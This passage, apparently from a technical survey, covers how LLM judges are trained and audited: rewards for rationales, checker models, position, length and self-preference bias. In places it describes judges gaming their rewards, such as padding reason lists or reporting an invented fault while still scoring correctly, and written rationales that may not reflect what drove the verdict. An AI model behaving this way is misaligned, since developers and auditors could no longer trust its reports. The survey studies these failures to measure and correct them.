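Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose reviewers made four points and the judge matches two of them. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 if the matches are its first and third reasons, but (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16 if they are its fourth and fifth. Training did not limit the number of reasons, and adding more at the end of the list never lowers the score, so the reward does little to discourage padding.

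Judges trained with this reward gave better verdicts than judges trained in the same way on the verdict alone:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen, 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen, 30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse. It lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25.1% to 21.1%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Little of the improvement carried over to creative writing, where the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

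Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the judge's rationales. The judge then began to give verdicts that contradicted them, which shows that a verdict does not necessarily follow from the rationale before it.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a correct verdict earns the judge a reward of 1, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human one. Most preference data have no human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the reward schemes for the two kinds of pairs.

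With MetaRM, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores in its table average 63.4%.) In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers guided only by a judge's critiques. On coding problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct when the critiques came from the new judge, and 82.3% when they came from a judge trained on verdicts alone. On maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. These results are better evidence that the critiques are informative than similarity scores are, because a program's tests do not depend on what a human reviewer wrote.

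### Checking a rationale without human reasons

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score rationales without using any human reasons. Their method, DeCert, has language models rate each rationale from 0 to 1 on three scales. *Soundness* falls if the rationale misdescribes an answer or draws a conclusion that its premises don't support. *Coverage* falls if the rationale overlooks important issues, which a separate model lists after reading only the question and the two answers. *Decision support* falls if the findings are too few or too mixed to settle the verdict.

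Decision support counts silence against the verdict. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that the chosen answer is better on criteria with a total weight of $W$ and leaves the others unmentioned. In the worst case, the rejected answer wins on all of those, which leaves a margin of $W - (1 - W)$. The method rescales this margin to run from 0 to 1:

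$$D = \frac{1 + W - (1 - W)}{2} = W$$

A rationale that establishes only correctness scores 0.40. If it also establishes that the chosen answer follows the instructions better, it scores 0.65. Any score above 0.5 means the verdict would stand even in the worst case. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scales, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer gives 6.62 hours, which is correct. The other divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets "about 5 minutes". Two sampled judgements chose the correct answer. One identified the faulty conversion and scored 0.98. The other called the five-minute figure "factually correct", preferred the first answer largely for its conventional presentation, and scored 0.49.

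Of about 8,000 preference pairs used for DPO training, roughly 3,000 were like this one, with two correct verdicts whose rationales differed in quality. Adding such pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge got it right with the answers in both orders. The judge's score for matching human reasons also rose, from 22.1% to 26.2%, though the training used no human reasons.

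The language models that produce these scores also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested the scoring by altering 2,000 judgements in several ways. The overall score fell noticeably for 89.5% of the judgements with fabricated evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for about a fifth of the rationales to which they had added only true but irrelevant details. Coverage looks like the weakest scale. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini, which listed the important issues for training, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified.

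### The second checker in DeepSeekMath-V2

A judge can give a mathematical proof the correct score but list the wrong faults. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a proof, lists its problems, and scores it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The reward for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ was $1 - |\hat{s} - s|$, where $s$ is the score a mathematician gave. If a proof deserved 0.5 because of a missing case, the judge could report a nonexistent algebra mistake, score the proof 0.5 and still earn the full reward.

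To prevent this, the team had mathematicians rate the judge's written analyses and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on their ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then decides whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's new reward multiplies the two assessments:

$$r = (1 - |\hat{s} - s|) \times q$$

Here $q$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis, and a badly formatted output gets a reward of 0. If the meta-verifier gives a 0 to the analysis containing the invented algebra mistake, the judge gets no reward even though its score is correct.

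The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. The judge had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so part of the gain may come from learning what earns them. Shao and colleagues argue that checking an alleged fault is easier than finding one, which would explain why a second checker can help. They later used repeated checks to label new proofs automatically, and report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. MetaCritic, the helper in EnGRICH, also checks critiques for errors, but it compares them with a list of key points, so it may miss an invented fault that the list doesn't mention.

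### Editing the rationale and watching the verdict

None of these rewards requires the verdict to depend on the rationale. Sun and colleagues tested a related property by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. The share of rationales that repeated an outdated claim fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The rationales became more sensitive to the answers, but something other than the rationales could still have caused the verdicts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not establish that the rationales reflect the model's "latent decision process".

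A direct test would be to edit the rationale and leave the answers unchanged. For the shirt question, a researcher could change "Answer A takes 20% of the wrong figure" to "Answer A takes 20% of the right figure", adjust the sentences that rely on it, and have the judge write only a new verdict. The researcher would also have to delete any sentence that states the winner, since the judge could copy it. A control edit that changes the wording but not the meaning would show whether rewording alone changes the verdict.

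The closest published test, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), studied LLaDA, a model that can fill in missing text in any order, on checking factual claims. The researchers could therefore supply either the justification or the verdict and have the model fill in the other. Its verdicts depended strongly on the quality of the justification. But its verdict was normally fixed within the first few steps, and it then wrote a justification that it went on to use. When the researchers forced a wrong verdict, 44% of the justifications supported the correct one instead.

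These findings suggest that a verdict may depend on the written reasons without being fully explained by them. A judge might favor one answer at the start, write reasons that suit it, and then rely on those reasons. Editing the reasons would then change the verdict, but reading them would not reveal the initial preference. LLaDA also works differently from ordinary judges, which write from left to right, so those judges may not behave the same way.

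Reward models offer only indirect evidence. The reward model in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* clearly responded to the critiques it read, but other models wrote them, and the study didn't edit individual reasons. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaced a reward model's own reasoning on 398 pairs with reasoning from a run where one grading criterion was altered, while keeping the original criteria in the prompt. The model's preference moved toward the answer that the altered criterion favoured. However, this model reasons in internal numerical states instead of words, so the experiment shows that its preference depends on reasoning nobody can read.

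*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also edited the activations of 41 judges. These edits could flip a verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the verdict first became detectable. This helps locate the decision within the network but does not test whether the written reasons explain it. There still seems to be no direct test of this on judges that compare answers and reason in words.

### Whether it matters what caused the verdict

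A judge is arguably useful even if its reasons did not cause its verdicts, because a policy in training receives only the score, and a reader can check a reason on its own merits. The DeepSeek result shows that rationales can improve considerably with no change in the accuracy of the scores.

An explanation may help people predict a model's behaviour even if it did not produce that behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for users and measured how much an explanation improved their predictions. For the weaker of two predictors, reasoning written before the answer improved accuracy by 0.302 on average, and explanations written afterwards by 0.315.

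The reply is that people then cannot audit the judge by reading its rationales. An auditor needs to know how the judge will treat future answers, and a true rationale only supports a single verdict. For example, a judge that favours the first answer whenever two are close could write only true rationales and never reveal that bias.

In medical screening, the gap between the stated reasons and the verdict can be large. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials and give reasons for rejecting them. The researchers edited the patients' records so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The best of the ordinary systems then reversed its rejection in 65.0% of cases, and another in only 48.9%. Some patients may have been ineligible for a further reason that the system hadn't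 mentioned, and the language model that vetted the edits may have made errors. But an incomplete list of reasons still misleads a doctor who relies on it to learn why a patient is ineligible.

An auditor can learn more by changing a detail that should not affect the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries and varied the labels that identified each summary as the work of a language model or older software. They hid the labels, showed the true ones, swapped them, or substituted an impressive but uninformative badge. The labels substantially affected both the verdicts and the explanations, even though the summaries stayed the same. A reader could not have detected the labels' influence from a single explanation. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to write notes with quotations from the source and then score from those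 notes without revising them.

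## Position bias and length bias

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two answers is the easiest irrelevant detail to change. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders. Each time, it chose the answer that came first and praised it as "more detailed". Each explanation looks reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other.

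### Telling bias from noise

A judge's verdict can change with the order of the answers even if the judge has no position bias. A judge that picks at random, for example, favours neither position but changes its verdict on about half of all pairs when the answers are swapped. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) therefore describes two measures. *Position consistency* is how often the same answer wins in both orders, and *preference fairness* is how far the judge favours one position over the other.

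Suppose four judges each compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties:

| Invented judge | Same answer wins both times | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times | Consistency | First place's share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 70 | 24 | 6 | 70% | 59% |
| Noisy | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 50% |
| Coin-tossing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

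The biased judge gives 200 verdicts, two for each pair, with the order of the answers swapped. On the 70 consistent pairs, the winning answer appears first once and second once, so each position gets 70 verdicts. On another 24 pairs, the judge picks the first position both times, which adds 48 verdicts and brings that position's total to 118 of 200, or 59%. The noisy judge is equally consistent, but its inconsistent verdicts favour neither position.

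Asking a judge the same question again, with the answers in the same order, helps to distinguish position bias from random noise. A noisy judge will sometimes change its verdict, but a judge that always picks the first answer will not. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls the consistency of these repeated verdicts *repetition stability*.

Published rates of inconsistent verdicts often mix position bias with random noise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Noise alone can produce an average rate of at most 50%, or 67% if the judge may declare ties, so the Llama model must favour one position. Noise alone could explain the other two rates, so they don't show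 whether those models are biased.

### Why close answers bring out the bias

If a judge added half a point to whichever answer came first, the order would change the verdict only when the answers differed in quality by less than half a point. If two answers deserve 9 and 5, the better one wins in either order. If they deserve 7.0 and 6.8, the better one wins 7.5 to 6.8 when it comes first but loses 7.3 to 7.0 when it comes second.

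Zheng and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs against LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, but on only 67.5% against Claude-v1, which was close to GPT-3.5 in quality. Its consistency also varied by subject: 86% on both maths and coding, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

A policy's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so a benchmark full of pairs in which one answer is clearly better will understate how much position bias affects training.

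### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues made their main 2023 test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers would be very similar. The prompt told the judges to avoid position bias. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer on 30.0% of pairs and the second on 5.0%, while Claude-v1 favoured the first on 75.0% and the second on none.

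Claude-v1 was partly biased toward the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias favoured the second answer.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench data in March and April 2026. They measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. On this material, the best recent judges show almost no overall preference for either position, while some widely used ones still show a large one.

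Harder questions made many judges less consistent. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

Low position bias on one task is little evidence of low bias on another. In the test by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split between positions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it gave order-dependent or otherwise inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. In both orders, it chose whichever summary was shown second on 794 of these pairs and whichever was shown first on one.

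Even the direction of position bias can vary between tests of the same model. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o mini favored the second answer by 273 pairs to 27. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), it favored the first, which won most trials on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore need to measure position bias with their own task and prompt, since a correction based on someone else's figures could make the bias worse.

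### Whether reasoning reduces position bias

Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the seven models that have it by default, so their figures don't show its effect on position bias. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes directly in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge with reasoning off and on over a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped.

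| Reasoning mode | Easy chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 95.3 | 72.8 | 88.9 | 76.4 | 83.4 |
| On | 95.3 | 80.0 | 93.4 | 96.4 | 91.3 |

The largest gain was in maths and code, where reasoning also raised the judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that picks the better answer in both orders is necessarily consistent, so reasoning may help mainly by making the better answer easier to identify. The experiment doesn't show which position the remaining inconsistent verdicts favoured.

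Multiple-choice questions provide indirect evidence that reasoning reduces position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option from A through D and found that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less with its reasoning mode on. The evidence is indirect because choosing the one correct option is a different task from comparing two acceptable responses.

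Reasoning can also make the remaining failures more extreme. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared a judge's numerical verdicts in the two orders. Judging without a rationale always lowered the mean squared difference, even when it raised the mean absolute difference. For example, if the verdicts on two pairs each shift by 0.5 when the order is swapped, the mean absolute difference is 0.5 and the mean squared difference is 0.25. If they shift by 0 and 0.9 instead, the mean absolute difference falls to 0.45 but the mean squared difference rises to 0.41. This fits the earlier finding that a rationale makes a verdict more certain, since a verdict that is nearly certain in both orders will either stay the same or reverse completely.

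Position can affect the reasoning itself, even in strong models. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. In the order where it chose correctly, its rationale identified the flaw in 92.0% of cases, so it could evidently find the flaw, but its choice still depended partly on which proposal came first. When the original came second, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence.

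### Judging both orders

The most direct remedy is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also judges pairs in both orders when it trains policies, then adds the two verdicts and discards any pair whose verdicts cancel out. The study notes that an unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a single readable verdict can still decide a pair.

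This doubles the number of judgements and discards some of them. For the biased judge in the invented table, 200 judgements would yield 70 usable pairs, and the 30 lost pairs would mostly be close ones. The filter also lets some random verdicts through. If a judge picked winners by coin toss, about 50 of its 100 pairs would pass, and on average half of those would have the wrong winner.

Showing the judge each pair once, in a random order, takes no extra compute. Position bias then tends to cancel out in an average over many pairs, such as a model's overall win rate. But each individual verdict is as biased as before, which is a problem for training because it uses the individual verdicts.

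Adding worked examples to the prompt is less dependable. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, three sample judgements raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same and each call became four times as expensive. The examples also shifted GPT-3.5's preference from the answer shown first to the one shown second.

### Training the judge to be consistent

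A developer can also train the judge to avoid position bias. If the better answer comes first more often in the training data, a judge can earn reward by favouring the first answer. Including every pair in both orders removes that incentive, because a judge that always picks the first answer is then right exactly half the time. This doubles the number of training examples.

J1 (Whitehouse et al.) tests a *consistency reward*, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. It compares this with ordinary training on one order or both, and with a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately and so cannot favour one for its position. All the judges in the table have 8 billion parameters. The last two columns show reversed verdicts for the pairwise judges and tied scores for the pointwise one.

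| Training | PPE: right in both orders | JudgeBench: right in both orders | PPE: reversed or tied | JudgeBench: reversed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 38.3 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 32.9 |
| Both orders | 39.1 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9 | 45.4 | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise | 53.8 | 57.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

Training on both orders did not reduce reversals on PPE Correctness, though it did on JudgeBench. The consistency reward reduced them on both benchmarks but did not improve accuracy on PPE, which averaged 58.8% over the two orders without the reward and 58.3% with it. Since the judge was right in both orders more often while its average accuracy barely changed, it must also have been wrong in both orders more often. By the paper's figures, that share rose from about 24% to 27%, as some verdicts that had changed with the order became consistently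 wrong.

Training may not have removed the judge's position bias. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on both orders of the responses was 11.7 points more accurate in one order than in the other. With the consistency reward, it was 12.3 points more accurate in the opposite order, which suggests that its bias had changed direction.

The pointwise judge's lead also depends on how ties and reversals are scored. Neither earns credit in the "right in both orders" columns, and pointwise judges have few of either. If each tie on PPE counts as half right, as a random guess would on average, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges. Pointwise judging removes position bias, but on PPE it doesn't seem to be better than pairwise judging at telling which answer is better.

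### A consistency bonus that teaches nothing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a different consistency reward for its reasoning judges, but later concluded that it had almost no effect. The judge writes eight rationales, each with a verdict, for each order of a pair. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each correct verdict earns an extra 1 if the majority verdict is correct in both orders.

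The bonus goes to every right verdict in the group or to none of them. Write $a_i$ for the ordinary reward of output $i$, either 1 or 0, and $c$ for the group's multiplier, which is 2 with the bonus and 1 without. The total reward is $c a_i$. Multiplying every reward by $c$ also multiplies their mean $\bar{a}$ and their standard deviation $s$ by $c$, so GRPO's normalisation gives:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{c a_i - c\bar{a}}{c s} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s}$$

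The multiplier cancels out when the advantages are computed. When six of the eight verdicts are right, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The bonus changes the rewards to 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantages stay the same. The only difference comes from a tiny constant the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

A developer would still see the average reward rise as the judge became more consistent, so the bonus would appear to be working. The study therefore doesn't attribute any of the judges' gains to the bonus.

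Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as in the GLM-5 formula, would keep the bonus but might not make it useful. The advantages in the example would double from +0.25 and −0.75 to +0.50 and −1.50. Training would then push harder on pairs where the judge's majority verdict is already right in both orders, but not on pairs where position changes the verdict.

J1's rule withholds a reward instead of adding one, so its effect does not cancel in the same way. If failure in one order reduces every reward in the other order's group to 0, the judge learns nothing from that group. If the software matches individual outputs across the two orders, some correct verdicts lose their reward and others keep it, which changes the advantages.

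Ordinary accuracy rewards already reduce position bias somewhat when the training data include both orders. Suppose a judge is right in seven of eight attempts when the better answer comes first, but in only three of eight when it comes second. GRPO treats the orders as separate groups and reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in groups where they are rarer, so each correct verdict gets an advantage of +0.38 in the first order and +1.29 in the second.

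### Length bias

*Length bias*, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer a longer answer even when the extra length adds nothing useful. It is harder to measure than position bias because length is sometimes a sign of quality. An answer may be longer because it explains its working or covers an important exception, so a fair judge may well choose the longer answer more than half the time.

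One way to test for length bias is to make an answer longer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Jayarao and colleagues had a model lengthen the worse answer in pairs with a checkable result, then counted how many of a small judge's verdicts stayed the same. With reasoning off, 59.5% of verdicts were unchanged on difficult chat and 88.3% on maths and code. With reasoning on, these figures rose to 71.9% and 95.1%, but the added length still changed more than a quarter of the verdicts on difficult chat.

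Norman and colleagues instead computed the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias has become much weaker, but warn against generalising from one prompt and one measure. A correlation also can't separate bias from merit. If longer answers are better on average in some set, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a figure near zero could even mean that the judge undervalues useful detail.

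Statistical correction estimates what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues applied the idea to the chat benchmark AlpacaEval in 2024. A simple version fits this formula to many verdicts:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\ell$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model's answer beats a rival's, $\ell$ is how much longer it is, $b$ is the effect of length, and $q$ is the advantage that remains at equal length. Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons with answers that are always 200 tokens longer, and $b$ is 0.2 per 100 tokens. The log-odds of a 62% win rate are 0.49. Subtracting 0.4 for length leaves 0.09, which corresponds to a corrected win rate of 52%.

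This correction removes the value of useful detail along with the bias, because $b$ includes both. A developer who has human votes on the same answers can also fit the formula to those votes. If people's choices give a $b$ of 0.15, only the excess of 0.05 per 100 tokens counts as the judge's bias, and the corrected win rate is 60%. This estimate assumes that people don't overvalue length themselves.

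A developer can correct a reward in the same way, by subtracting an amount for each extra token. If the deduction is too small, some of the length bias remains, and if it is too large, the reward favors answers that leave things out.

### Why voting removes neither bias

Voting cannot average out a bias, and can amplify it, because the bias pushes every vote in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge picks the first with probability 0.7. If the judge votes 11 times independently, with the answers in the same order each time, the first answer wins the majority 92% of the time.

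Judges can be very stable and still biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and also the largest position bias. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, to match a judge's own majority over 50 trials with 95% probability. Matching that majority shows what the judge prefers, but not whether it is right.

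Voting can still make a pairwise judge more consistent when noise causes some of its reversals. Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1 was right in both orders more often as they sampled more verdicts. Splitting the votes equally between the two orders also helps with position bias, because each answer is then in the favoured position equally often. Voting can't offset length bias in a similar way, because the longer answer is longer in every vote.

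## Self-preference: when a judge favours its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own model's answers may be right, because a strong model's answers are often better than its rivals'.

Suppose three judges each compare their own model's answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct:

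| Invented judge | Own answers that are correct | Own answer chosen when correct | Own answer chosen when wrong | Win rate for own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| Error-prone | 70 | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% |
| Self-favouring | 50 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |

The win rate is the same for all three. Subtracting the share of correct answers exposes the third judge, which awards itself 20 wins too many. It misses the second, which chose a third of its own wrong answers but also rejected ten of its own correct ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this difference into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

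$$\text{bias} = (1 - a)\,h - a\,(1 - l)$$

Here $a$ is the share of the judge's own answers that are correct, $h$ is how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong, and $l$ is how often it does so when the answer is right. For the error-prone judge, the two parts are 0.3 × 1/3 and 0.7 × 1/7. Both equal 0.1, so the bias is zero. Studies of harmful self-preference therefore concentrate on $h$.

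### Family, familiarity and labels

Three other tendencies can look like self-preference. A judge may favour any model from its own family, such as an earlier version from the same developer. It may favour text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Or it may react to a label in the prompt that names the author.

The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*. If a judge gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the perplexity is:

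$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model assigns every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it assigns every token 0.1. A model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity under that model.

Some apparent self-preference is a preference for machine-written text in general. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then act as recruiters. After controlling for quality, most of the larger models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, and GPT-4o's bias exceeded 80%. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own versions over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own, with a bias of 69% against Llama's versions and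 28% against GPT-4o's.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports family preference in the scoring of image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored their own and one another's captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how harshly each judge scored and how well each captioner scored overall. All twelve models still favoured their own captions, and in some families models also favoured captions by their relatives. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and overlapping training data are responsible, but they did not test this by varying either one.

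### Comparing the judge with people

To separate self-preference from answer quality, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured bias as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model's answer. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers (1,852 of 1,960) but 42.5% of the votes against them (118 of 278). The difference of 0.520 was the largest of the eight. Three judges had negative scores, which means they undervalued their own answers.

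This measure assumes that votes for and against the judge's model are equally reliable, which is unlikely when one model usually wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote correctly 90% of the time. They prefer GPT-4 in 82 pairs and are right about 81 of them, but they prefer the rival in 18 pairs and are right about only 9. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, so it would get a bias score of 0.49. Voting errors alone could therefore produce a score close to the one GPT-4 received, although GPT-4 may still favour its own answers.

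Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression to separate quality, severity and favour. In slightly simplified form, the score from judge $j$ is:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j \,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j \,[\text{answer from the same family}]$$

$S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores. Each bracket is 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_j$ measures family preference. If we leave out the constants $\alpha$ and $\delta_j$, a judge with $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$ would score an answer with $S = 0.5$ at 0.40 if another model wrote it and at 0.65 if the judge wrote it itself.

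The team applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts. People and the same nine models had scored the answers on up to six criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

Unlike a direct comparison of scores, the regression allows for judges that are harsher or more lenient than people. But it assumes that the human scores measure quality well. Suppose a fair judge's own answers average 0.8 in quality and other models' answers average 0.6, and half the variation in human scores among answers from the same source is noise. The regression would estimate $\beta_j$ at 0.5 instead of 1, so it would attribute only 0.1 of the 0.2 gap to quality and the other 0.1 to self-preference.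 In this study all three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28.

### Questions with known answers

Answers to maths and coding problems can be checked without relying on human opinion. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and code. When exactly one answer was correct, the better problem-solvers were usually the better judges. On the maths set MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97.3% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86.2% of the time. The first figure is high despite this because such cases were rare for so strong a model.

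The 86.2% looks damning, but a judge that got a question wrong may not understand the question well enough to judge any answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this with a substitution. They kept the question and the correct answer, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that a judge assigned to the wrong answer:

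| Judge | Benchmark | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (factual) | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU (factual) | 43.2 | 42.3 | +0.9 |

Across nine datasets, the substitution accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The effect varied widely between judges. On MATH500 the average reduction was 98.8%, but seven of the eleven judges had scores that fell below zero, which offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B that kept a bias of 20 points. Larger models generally kept more of their self-preference than smaller ones.

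The substitution assumes the two wrong answers are equally convincing. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak one's, in which case the difference would still include some false self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately with substitutes from models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

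### Pairs of equal quality

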